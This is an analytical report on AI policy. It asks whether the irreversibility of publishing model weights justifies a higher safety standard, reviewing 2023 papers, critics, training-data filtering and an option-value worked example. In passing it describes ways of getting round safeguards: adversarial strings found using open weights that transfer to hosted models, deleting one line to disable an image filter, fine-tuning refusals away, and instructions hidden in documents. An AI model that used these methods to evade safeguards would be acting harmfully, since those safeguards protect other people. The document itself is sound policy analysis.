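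The paper comes closest to stating directly that release cannot be reversed in its advice on what to do after deployment. It says developers should be able to "quickly roll back deployed models on short notice", for example by not open-sourcing them until that seems safe enough. A footnote makes an argument from option value: a developer may be able to change how a model is available only if the model has not yet proliferated, which is a key reason for staged release and structured access. The paper also advises against uses in which suddenly withdrawing a model would be too dangerous. A hospital that relied on a hosted model for urgent decisions would be an obvious example.

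"Frontier AI Regulation" does not discuss recalling weights in its section on licensing, but irreversibility helps to explain why its authors took licensing seriously. A regulator that acts after a release can fine the company or bar it from the market, but neither penalty retrieves the file. Requiring a licence before wide deployment can prevent the release. They added that governments might also need to license development, because thieves can take a model before anyone deploys it. They would have reserved licensing for the riskiest activities, and thought that imposing it on the AI systems of 2023 could be excessive.

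In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues considered exempting any model trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, which the US government adopted as a reporting threshold that October. They estimated that the computing for a training run of this size would cost about $100 million or more. Releasing weights creates a loophole in such a rule. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 calculations and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The final model has used 1.1 × 10^26 calculations, but each company has stayed below the limit, and the second has paid only about $20 million. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for open-sourcing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Concern about irreversible release could therefore lead to regulation of models that nobody considers dangerous yet.

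The limitations section covers how dangerous future models will be, how well anyone can anticipate the risks, and whether defenders will benefit more than attackers. It does not list irreversibility among the assumptions that need scrutiny.

These details come from the November 2023 version of the paper. The overall position was the same in July, since the abstract has not changed and passages that a critic quoted that month, including the one on open-sourcing, reappear word for word. The critic did not quote the footnotes on late discovery and roll-back, so those may have been added after July.

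### Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, who in 2019 had estimated the cost of copying GPT-2, criticized the paper. Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI gave him the paper before publication, and another of its authors, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his objections. Four days after the paper appeared, Howard agreed in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that weights are trivially easy to copy, but drew the opposite conclusion to the paper's.

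Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A government that insists on a guarantee must keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. But people inside the company that makes the model can still alter it, study it and use it to build better ones. He thought that if AI became extremely powerful, this difference in access could make a few organisations more powerful than any state.

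Howard argued that everyone who wanted power or money would then try to get a full model. He thought hundreds of companies could afford to train one, and others would resort to bribery, blackmail or theft. He expected the controls to fail against these people while stopping academics and others who might help with defence. He also disliked the word "proliferation", which people associate with nuclear weapons, and noted that copying software is usually called "installing" or "sharing".

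He proposed regulating the uses of AI instead. A model only turns numbers into other numbers until someone connects it to a system that can act. He would make people liable for the harm they do with AI, require disclosure when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly.

Howard's warning about concentrated power is serious, but he describes two different futures. In one, a few companies monopolise the best models. In the other, the weights leak to organised crime, governments and anyone who knows where to look online. The second would be dangerous, but it would not leave a few companies in sole control. His proposal on liability also works best for people who can be identified and have something to lose. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that regulating identifiable users in sensitive industries would miss criminals and hostile governments.

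Howard also applied the irreversibility argument to regulation, writing that its effects "may turn out to be impossible to undo". He wanted society to keep its options open while it learned more. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, later told the podcast host Wiblin of a similar fear, that by making rules early we could "lock ourselves in" to a bad arrangement. The warning is fair, and Anderljung and colleagues had accepted part of it, writing that premature government action could "risk ossification". But a legislature can repeal a bad licensing law, even if the companies that profit from it resist, while nobody has an equivalent power over published weights.

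The paper and its launch post partly addressed concerns about concentration of power. In the post, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, Whittlestone accepted that critics had reasonably called licensing anti-competitive, and suggested rules against abuse of market dominance, wide access to low-risk systems, and liability for some harms even when a company had met its licence conditions. The paper's limitations section also mentions centralised power and abuse by governments. The proposed measures might restrain the companies that hold the best models, but those companies would still have abilities that outsiders lacked, which was Howard's main complaint.

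The authors thought governments should regulate more than how people use models. In a July 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Anderljung said that if a way of training models turned out to produce ones that could help with biological weapons, the law should prevent companies from developing such models at all. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a later article that GovAI also published under the same main title, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued for governing how developers build advanced models and make them available, as well as how people use them.

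Howard divides developing a model from using it, but leaves out releasing it. He was right that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, but publishing the weights determines who can use it and whether anyone can stop them. A government could let companies train whatever they liked and require approval only before they released the weights. That would interfere less with research than licensing development, but it would do nothing about theft of the weights, and it could worsen the problem Howard raised by giving companies another reason to keep their best models to themselves.

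## How did the open-sourcing paper of September 2023 use the argument?

Seger and colleagues submitted *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* on 29 September 2023, twelve weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. They stated outright that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and that "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize", a point the July paper had mostly left to footnotes.

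About half of the paper's more than twenty authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. They wrote about "highly capable" models, which handle a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They chose this term over "frontier" because the frontier keeps moving, but a model that could help somebody build a weapon stays dangerous after newer models overtake it.

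### Two statements of the claim

In the introduction, Seger and colleagues give two other reasons why releasing weights is riskier than hosted access before they raise irreversibility. Users can get around the developer's safeguards, and they can fine-tune the model to do harmful things that it did not do when the developer tested it. Seger and colleagues then add that nobody can undo the release, so if a model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, people can go on using the flawed version. They argue that a patch is least likely to reach the users it matters most for, because those who want to exploit the flaw have a reason to refuse it.

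The paper repeats the claim at the start of its chapter on risks, where it says that the lack of an "undo" function intensifies the harm from both malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws. It adds that a patch would not help if criminals find a model particularly useful for scams or hacking even though it works exactly as its developer intended. Publishing only part of a system may not be a safe compromise either, since others can sometimes rebuild the rest. The paper's example is RedPajama, a project that recreated LLaMA's training data to build open models.

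Neither statement cites a source, evidently because Seger and colleagues thought the point needed no defence. They cite one only near the end, where they call the decision irreversible again and refer to an August 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre.

### Three factors, and what irreversibility adds to them

Seger and colleagues rest their case on three main factors, and irreversibility is not one of them.

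The first is that upcoming models may pose extreme risks, meaning risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. A model might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume, as the July paper did, that the next generation of models could pose such risks.

The second is that open release may help attackers more than defenders. Some safeguards are very easy to remove. Anyone could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Released weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers had used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies could respond with new defences, but nobody could update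 every copy of the open models.

Attackers do not need much money either. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, but about $4 an hour to run on rented processors. At that price, $1.7 million would pay for 48 years of continuous use.

The third factor is that developers can pursue the benefits of openness in other ways. They can give auditors and researchers special access, pay the public to report dangerous behaviour, or let citizens' assemblies help decide how to use AI. These substitutes were largely untried. In an early trial, OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for reports of problems with ChatGPT and got more than 1,500 submissions, but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed.

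Two months later, the lead author, Elizabeth Seger, guessed in a podcast interview with Filan (2023) that other methods could provide the vast majority of open release's benefit to safety research. She thought they would do less well at replacing outside evaluation of models. They would also take more money and organisation, while open release delivers all its benefits at once.

Irreversibility makes the first two factors worse by prolonging the harm. Suppose a flaw in a model lets criminals commit ten extra frauds a month. If a host fixes it after two months, the total is 20 extra frauds. If criminals keep using downloaded copies at the same rate for five years, the total is 600. Permanence does not make a harmless model harmful, so the argument depends on the first factor being true of some models.

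If a release could be undone, the case for caution would be much weaker but would not disappear. Relying on a recall would be reasonable for a model that might help with fraud, but not for one that might help with a biological attack, because one successful attack before the recall could be catastrophic.

### Is open-source software different?

People who favour open AI models often point to open-source software. Programmers can find and fix its flaws, which usually helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody can recall old copies of a program either, so irreversibility alone cannot justify treating models differently.

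Seger and colleagues accept that openness has generally worked well for software. Using Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework, they explain that this is because attackers would probably find many software flaws anyway, and patches usually work completely and are easy to distribute.

A dangerous behaviour in an AI model is harder to fix. Researchers may not know what causes it, because they understand little of how large models work inside. If the cause is bias in the training data, they may not be able to remove all of that bias. Models also have trouble telling their owner's instructions from instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Some misuse can be reduced only by changing society.

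The comparison is less clear on whether fixes get adopted. In one chapter Seger and colleagues say that software can easily be updated automatically, and a few pages later they report that users and downstream developers "more often than not" fail to install patches, even when the licence requires it. Both can be true, because a web browser can update itself, but a component that programmers have built into their own product stays out of date until they replace it, and their customers may not know it is there. Much old software therefore remains unpatched, and attackers can go on exploiting it.

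This weakens the claim that models are special because developers cannot enforce updates. The better argument is that users may not want the update. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it and may make the program work better, while a safety patch for a model often removes something the user could do before, mainly to protect other people. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator has a reason to keep the old version, as does someone who makes abusive images. In the interview, Seger said she did not know whether people were slower to update AI models, so this was a prediction based on incentives.

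Filan gave an example of this. His colleagues had found easy ways to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. KataGo's developers tried to patch the weakness, and the researchers tested each fix and published the results. Players wanted these updates because they made the program stronger. Seger agreed that this was a huge benefit of open development, but thought it would be harder to achieve with the safety problems of large models. Filan also noted that his colleagues had not strictly needed the weights, since they could have found the weakness by playing against the program many times. People can still discover flaws in a model that its developer hosts, but hosting lets the developer act on what they find.

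He then asked about defence in the wider world, such as whether others could use an open model to design a treatment if someone used it to design a pathogen. Seger was wary of relying on ever stronger technology to control the previous generation, and preferred to prevent the misuse. She admitted that she was not answering the question very well. The comparison with software does not settle the question, because that comparison mostly concerns flaws in the model itself. Seger and colleagues called their view of the balance tentative and expected the balance to vary by model and use.

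### Testing, staging and waiting

Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the modified versions of a model that users might later make. A hosted model that refuses to discuss weapons may be safe enough if its host can maintain the refusal. Before releasing the weights, the developer should ask how easily someone could remove the refusal, and should let outside testers try by fine-tuning the model. They asked for a more thorough assessment than usual, and the reason they gave was that releasing weights is irreversible. They conceded that it is hard to foresee how people will fine-tune a model, so even a thorough assessment will miss things.

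Seger and colleagues also proposed a version of staged release that accounts for irreversibility better than OpenAI's did in 2019, when each stage was itself permanent. A developer would offer successively larger versions of a model through an API and decide about the weights afterwards, so it could withdraw the current version if it saw problems.

The paper added that a developer that has to introduce many safety measures between stages of release should expect misuse after open release, because users could remove those measures. A trial with few problems is weaker evidence of safety, since it reveals little about kinds of fine-tuning that the host did not allow. Staging also delays the benefits to users, and competitors may take the market in the meantime.

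Seger and colleagues mainly advised governments and developers to accept that some models would be too dangerous to release openly, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to release later, as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved. This advice relies on an asymmetry, though they do not call it that, because a developer can stop withholding a model at any time but cannot withdraw it once it is released. They did not say how anyone would know when a model had become safe to release, which was also EFF's complaint about GPT-2.

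Irreversibility also affected Seger and colleagues' choice between regulation and liability. The prospect of paying for foreseeable harm may encourage developers to take care, but courts can enforce liability only after release, and may struggle to assign blame when a criminal has used the model. The researchers therefore saw regulation as the only way to enforce compliance before weights become public. They acknowledged its drawbacks, including the danger that companies would use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over open competitors.

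### The people who link 2019 to 2023

Several people who had worked on release decisions in 2019 contributed to the two papers of 2023. Jess Whittlestone, who had helped to describe the access ratchet, and Miles Brundage, who had worked on OpenAI's long report about GPT-2, co-wrote the July paper. Aviv Ovadya, Whittlestone's co-author on the access ratchet paper, co-wrote the September paper. Its acknowledgements include Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report and whose scale of access the paper reproduces, and Toby Shevlane, who had proposed structured access. Anderljung and Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers.

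The texts do not support tracing "no undo" to the access ratchet. Seger and colleagues cite the GPT-2 report, Shevlane's chapter and the July paper, but not the access ratchet paper or the 2020 page on which OpenAI explained that it could not adjust access to an open-source model. They do cite another paper by Whittlestone and Ovadya, in a sentence that describes developers as "powerless to backtrack" on harms from their models. These citations do not establish who first used the "undo" wording or where the group got the idea.

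Commenting on a draft does not imply agreement with it either. The acknowledgements also thank Stella Biderman and Peter Cihon, who five months later co-wrote a paper that found the evidence for such warnings incomplete.

### Critics accepted the premise and questioned the evidence

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that "open release of model weights is irreversible", but objected that research had rarely established how much risk a release adds to what people could already do. They judged the analysis incomplete in six of seven studies, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but cannot by itself show an increase in risk.

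The paper's claims about biological weapons drew sharper criticism. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, posted on 2 November 2023, forum user freedomandutility (2023) recommended an essay that had checked the paper's citations on the subject. The user agreed with the essay that policy papers were making overconfident claims and citing work that did not support those claims, and asked for better experiments.

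One of the main pieces of evidence in the September paper was Anthropic's report on its tests with biosecurity experts. Anthropic concluded that a language model without safeguards could speed up a wrongdoer's work compared with internet access alone. It said the effect was probably small at the time but likely to matter within two or three years. This was a developer's summary of its own tests, and much of the case depended on its forecast. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that compared language models with internet access and found no significant increase in people's access to the information needed for an attack.

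Seger and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. In a footnote, they wrote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky and made no predictions about the next generation. Yet they advised assuming that the next generation could pose extreme risks and preparing at once. This advice is consistent with the footnote if the assumption is a precaution, but a reader could easily take it for a forecast. Seger also told Filan that theirs was "not an anti-open source paper", and that she favoured open release for the vast majority of systems.

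Results from 2024 cannot refute a claim about later models. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The timing fits Anthropic's 2023 forecast, although being unable to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than demonstrating one.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

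In 2023 Seger and colleagues wrote that no method could reliably stop users from getting around the safeguards on released weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) similarly reported that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo the safeguards then available. Those safeguards mostly train a finished model to suppress knowledge it has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

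They used a list of keywords to pick out training documents that might concern dangerous biology. In one version, they discarded every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8 or 9 percent of the total. In another, for the last part of training, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text.

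The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards could withstand.

This is progress on the problem that Seger and colleagues described, and they had recommended the same approach. They wrote that because safeguards are often so easy to remove, it can be better not to give a model the worrying ability in the first place. Their example was Stability AI's filtering of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

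The method is still not a reliable safeguard. A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique helped against this, but none of their defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Developers also have to get the filtering right before release, because they cannot remove anything they missed from copies that people already have.

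It is uncertain how well filtering will work for larger models and other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering (2026)* describes a method that removes individual word pieces instead of whole documents, and that became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much training computation as an unfiltered one to reach a given level in the unwanted subject. But the largest open models are far bigger, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether bigger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. They also doubt that filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking computer systems and defending them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the approach promising for open-weight models, but warns that filtering very large datasets is expensive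 and error-prone and can make the data worse.

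## Does irreversibility justify a higher standard for weight release?

Irreversibility justifies a higher standard for some models. A developer has reason to want stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights if the model might cause serious additional harm, waiting would reveal more about the danger, and nobody else is about to publish an equivalent. People disagree mostly about how often these conditions hold.

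In full, the argument is:

1. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, but it can later release weights it has withheld.
2. When it decides, it does not know whether the release would add serious harm to what people can already do.
3. If it waits, it can learn more about this.
4. Nobody else will publish an equivalent model in the meantime.
5. Therefore, the developer should accept a smaller chance of serious harm when it releases weights than it would if it could recall them.

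Even opponents of precaution accept the premise that releasing weights may be irreversible. Brooks (2025) argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that governments should permit powerful open models by default, but concedes that such models "may be impossible to withdraw from circulation". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that an opened model "cannot later be closed or effectively contained".

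The conclusion is about the standard of evidence, and many models could meet a higher one. Whether a developer should release a particular model also depends on what the public would lose by waiting.

### Option value

Economists developed this kind of reasoning in the 1970s to analyze land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. A government that preserves the forest can still allow logging later, but it cannot get the old forest back once it has been logged. If the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, it has a reason to wait. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

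*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes Arrow and Fisher's conclusion that anyone weighing an irreversible decision should adjust its expected benefits "to reflect the loss of options it entails". The size of this adjustment is the option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. The truth comes out at the start of the second, and the option value is:

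option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the truth, and the second is what they can expect if they have to choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information and choose as before. It also doesn't depend on people disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, including himself, left this difference out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average.

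In later work that Sunstein quotes, Fisher names three conditions for an option value: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one irreversible choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is deciding, over two periods of equal length, whether to release its weights. Public weights would bring benefits worth 10 in each period. There is a 4 percent chance that the model is harmful, in which case public weights would also do 200 of damage in each period. The expected damage is 0.04 × 200 = 8 per period. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful. The numbers are invented, and the example does not discount later benefits.

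| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Release now, if recall were possible | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as releasing now. Releasing now is still better than never releasing, so an analyst who compared only those two choices would approve it. If the developer could recall the weights, it would do best to release them immediately and withdraw them if the model turned out to be harmful. The two cases differ only in whether the weights can be recalled, so irreversibility alone changes the best choice from releasing now to waiting.

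In the second period, a developer that knows the truth can expect 9.6, while one that must decide without knowing it can expect 2. The option value is the difference, 7.6. Waiting means giving up the 2 the developer could have expected from the first period, so the net gain from waiting is 5.6. Economists have used "option value" for both 7.6 and 5.6, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how they are related. In this example, waiting is better if the value of learning is greater than what the developer could have expected from the first period.

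A small change in the probability of harm can reverse the answer. If the probability is 2 percent instead of 4, releasing now is worth 20 − 8 = 12 and waiting is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. The break-even point is about 2.6 percent. If the developer could recall the weights, it should release at any probability below 5 percent. Irreversibility therefore justifies a higher standard in this example, because it roughly halves the risk that the developer should accept.

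The standard rises further if the harm lasts longer. Over n periods, releasing now is worth n(10 − 200p), where p is the chance that the model is harmful, and waiting for one period is worth (n − 1) × 10(1 − p). Releasing now is better only if p is below 1/(19n + 1), which is about 0.5 percent for ten periods. The threshold with recall stays at 5 percent, because a developer that can recall the weights risks only one period of damage, however long the model would otherwise circulate.

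The example assumes that damage builds up steadily, as it might with fraud. Being able to recall a model would help much less against a single catastrophic attack. Sunstein adds that irreversibility justifies precaution only if the loss is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions.

### Would the release add to the harm?

The 200 in the example must include only damage that would not happen without the release. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. If criminals could do three quarters of the damage with existing tools, the release would add only 50 per period. Releasing now would then be worth 20 − 4 = 16, well above the 9.6 for waiting, even though it would be just as irreversible.

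Kapoor and colleagues want anyone who warns of a danger from open models to take six steps: say who would misuse the model and how, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two kinds of misuse. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too, with better access to their own systems. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models can be fine-tuned on a particular person, and people with no expertise can then use the result. Many of these models also run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor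 and colleagues expected people to keep misusing the released models even if future ones had robust safeguards.

Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility cannot tell a developer which releases are dangerous.

Defenders of precaution can reply that waiting has option value precisely because evidence is lacking. If a model has a 4 percent chance of being harmful, researchers will usually find no evidence of harm before release, and waiting may still be right. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover unforeseen risks, weigh benefits against risks, or account for what is lost by withholding a model, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself.

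But this reply could justify delaying any release if anyone can make up the 4 percent. In the example, the developer should wait if the risk is 4 percent and release if it is 2 percent, and it is hard to see what test could distinguish between those risks for an unfamiliar danger. The argument is useful when there is some specific reason to think that the risk is well above or below the threshold. Near the threshold, it is mostly a reason to seek better estimates.

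Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, thinks governments should restrict open models only when evidence makes them confident that there is an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He notes that people would not accept restrictions on speech or electricity without specific evidence of harm. This presumption is sensible for most models, but it works badly where the evidence would appear only after release, since a restriction could no longer affect the copies people had downloaded.

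A finding of low marginal risk can also go out of date as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues said in 2024 that their judgement about software flaws assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an open model called GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. The 2024 judgement therefore cannot be assumed to hold for models released now. This does not show that closed models are safer, since their hosts may struggle to tell an attacker from someone testing a product's security.

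### Will waiting teach the developer anything?

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if it would not reduce the uncertainty. Suppose that in the worked example the developer has only a probability q of learning the truth by waiting, and otherwise releases the model in the second period without knowing more. Waiting is then worth 2 + 7.6q. This is more than the 4 for releasing now if q is above about 26 percent, so a developer can justify a delay without being certain to learn the truth.

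One objection is that people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators learn this way, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. Weight release cannot be reversed, so Gans's result supports fast adoption of hosted models more than it supports publishing weights.

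A version of the objection more specific to weights is that withholding them slows the learning that was supposed to justify the delay, if outsiders with the weights would find the dangers fastest. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need weights for several kinds of work on safety and on how models function, and that the safety measures on hosted models can interfere with that work. For example, researchers who wanted to simulate how people behave online, including how they abuse one another, needed models without safety filters.

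The usual reply is to let people use a model in ways the developer can still stop. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial and, after a trial, use its results to decide whether to release the model publicly or withdraw it. Such a trial works for weights only if the developer keeps them private until the trial ends.

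Other economists reach similar conclusions about timing. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about risks over time, it should adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that people can expand but never scale back. People can learn about it by using it more, which risks permanently expanding something dangerous, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

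In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned, and the company may not care enough about harm to others. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how much the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as information arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows if it wants to keep its options open.

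A developer could easily apply such a cap to hosted access by admitting more users each month. A cap is harder to apply to weights, because publishing them extends access from a few users to anyone in one step. Any gradual expansion has to come before publication, through hosting, controlled research access or the release of smaller models.

A developer learns little from hosting a model about what people could do with it after fine-tuning away its safeguards, so the developer has to test that directly. OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. The useful thing to learn from testing was how dangerous such versions would be, since OpenAI could have predicted without any delay that people would make them.

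Waiting can also teach too slowly. A year would not have been long enough to discover GPT-3's gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### Will someone else publish an equivalent first?

Suppose that by the second period there is a probability r that others will publish an equivalent model. If they do, the public gets the benefits and the expected damage whatever the first developer decides, so the second period is worth 2 instead of 9.6. Waiting is then worth:

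9.6 − 7.6r

Releasing now is worth 4, so it is the better choice when r is above about 0.74. This reasoning led many people in 2019 to doubt the value of withholding GPT-2, which two students eventually replicated and published.

Replication changes the result only if the model is harmful, because the first developer would publish a safe one anyway. So r should be the chance that others would publish a *harmful* equivalent. If the first developer discovers a danger and warns its rivals, some of them may hold back, and r will be lower than the chance that they could build such a model. Another laboratory's model might also match the first in general ability without having the same dangerous skill.

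The best current guide to r is how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, and the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. Claude Fable 5.1, also closed, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

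The gap varies with the date and the measure:

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B, on release | 71 days |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, on release | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, on release | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, on release | 175 days |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Open models may therefore be further behind than their scores on well-known tests suggest. However, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports an index on which that model scored 55, ahead of several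 leading closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

As a rough illustration, suppose equivalents appear at random times, on average three months after a closed model. The chance that one appears is then about 28 percent within a month and about 98 percent within a year. It passes 74 percent after about four months, so with the other numbers in the example unchanged, waiting is worthwhile only if the developer can learn the truth within about that time.

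Slow learning and fast replication together therefore weaken the argument more than either does alone. If q is the chance of learning the truth in time and r is the chance of replication, and the two are independent, waiting is worth 2 + 7.6q(1 − r). When both are 50 percent, waiting is worth 3.9, slightly less than the 4 for releasing now. With only one of the two problems, waiting would still be worth more than releasing now.

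A short gap also makes the decision less important. If someone else is certain to publish an equivalent by the second period, releasing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 2. Waiting then prevents little harm, but the public also loses only one period of benefits.

These figures depend on what companies are willing to publish, which can change. Brooks notes that Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, has suggested it may keep its most advanced ones private. Without the weights published by companies outside the United States, the gap on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. Raschka warns that laboratories may reach a given score with private models well before the public sees one, so a developer may have more time to test a model than the gap suggests.

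Moonshot has commercial reasons to keep publishing weights, and a rival's warning might not outweigh them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights would let other businesses run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone.

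If every laboratory publishes because the others might, r is high only because they all reason this way. The developer making the decision still faces a high r.

### Can withholding do lasting harm?

The argument treats withholding as the choice that a developer can reverse, though some effects of withholding may also last. Sunstein observes that there can be irreversible losses on both sides of a decision, as with climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on cutting them cannot be recovered, which some people have used as a reason to wait. The theory of option value can support either position, depending on which loss is larger.

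Every delay is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can go back and use the model in the months it was unavailable. The worked example already includes this loss, which is real for the businesses concerned. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a founder who cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing by using open models. But a business that overpays for a few months can still switch when a cheaper model appears.

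The more serious worry is that delay changes who has power. Brooks thinks that if the best open models always stay behind closed ones, users will come to depend on a handful of companies whose systems they cannot inspect or alter, which he calls "digital feudalism". By August 2025, he reports, developers had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama. Developers might never build some of these models if they had to ask a host's permission, and businesses organised around a closed service could find it hard to leave.

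Kapoor and colleagues add that when many products rely on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them. They compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that mattered so much because most of the world's computers used chips from the same few designers. Open models are easier to adapt, so they may lead to more varied products, but Kapoor and colleagues do not expect them to reduce concentration in the market for chips and computing.

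In the worked example, waiting is ahead by 5.6. If a delay did lasting damage worth more than that, the developer should release now. That damage would have to exceed half of what the public gains from the weights in a whole period. One developer seems unlikely to do so much damage by holding back one model for a few months, especially when other companies are publishing good ones. It is more plausible that a law keeping every leading model closed for years would do that much. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general ban than against a short delay.

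*Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats openness itself as an option to preserve. It recommends selective openness, along with measures now to keep safe open release possible later, when models may be more capable and harder to govern. If developers lose the habit of publishing weights, or nobody works on making open models safe, a decision to wait may become permanent without anyone choosing that.

A developer loses less by waiting if it hosts the model in the meantime. Suppose hosting in the first period provides half the benefits of public weights and, if the model is harmful, causes half the damage. The first period is then worth 5 − 4 = 1, and hosting followed by release if safe is worth 1 + 9.6 = 10.6. At a 2 percent chance of harm, hosting first is worth 3 + 9.8 = 12.8, slightly more than the 12 for releasing immediately. A developer that can host its model well therefore has reason to wait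 at some levels of risk where it would otherwise release the weights immediately. Hosting does not resolve Brooks's complaint about dependence, since everyone who uses the model in the meantime still relies on its host.

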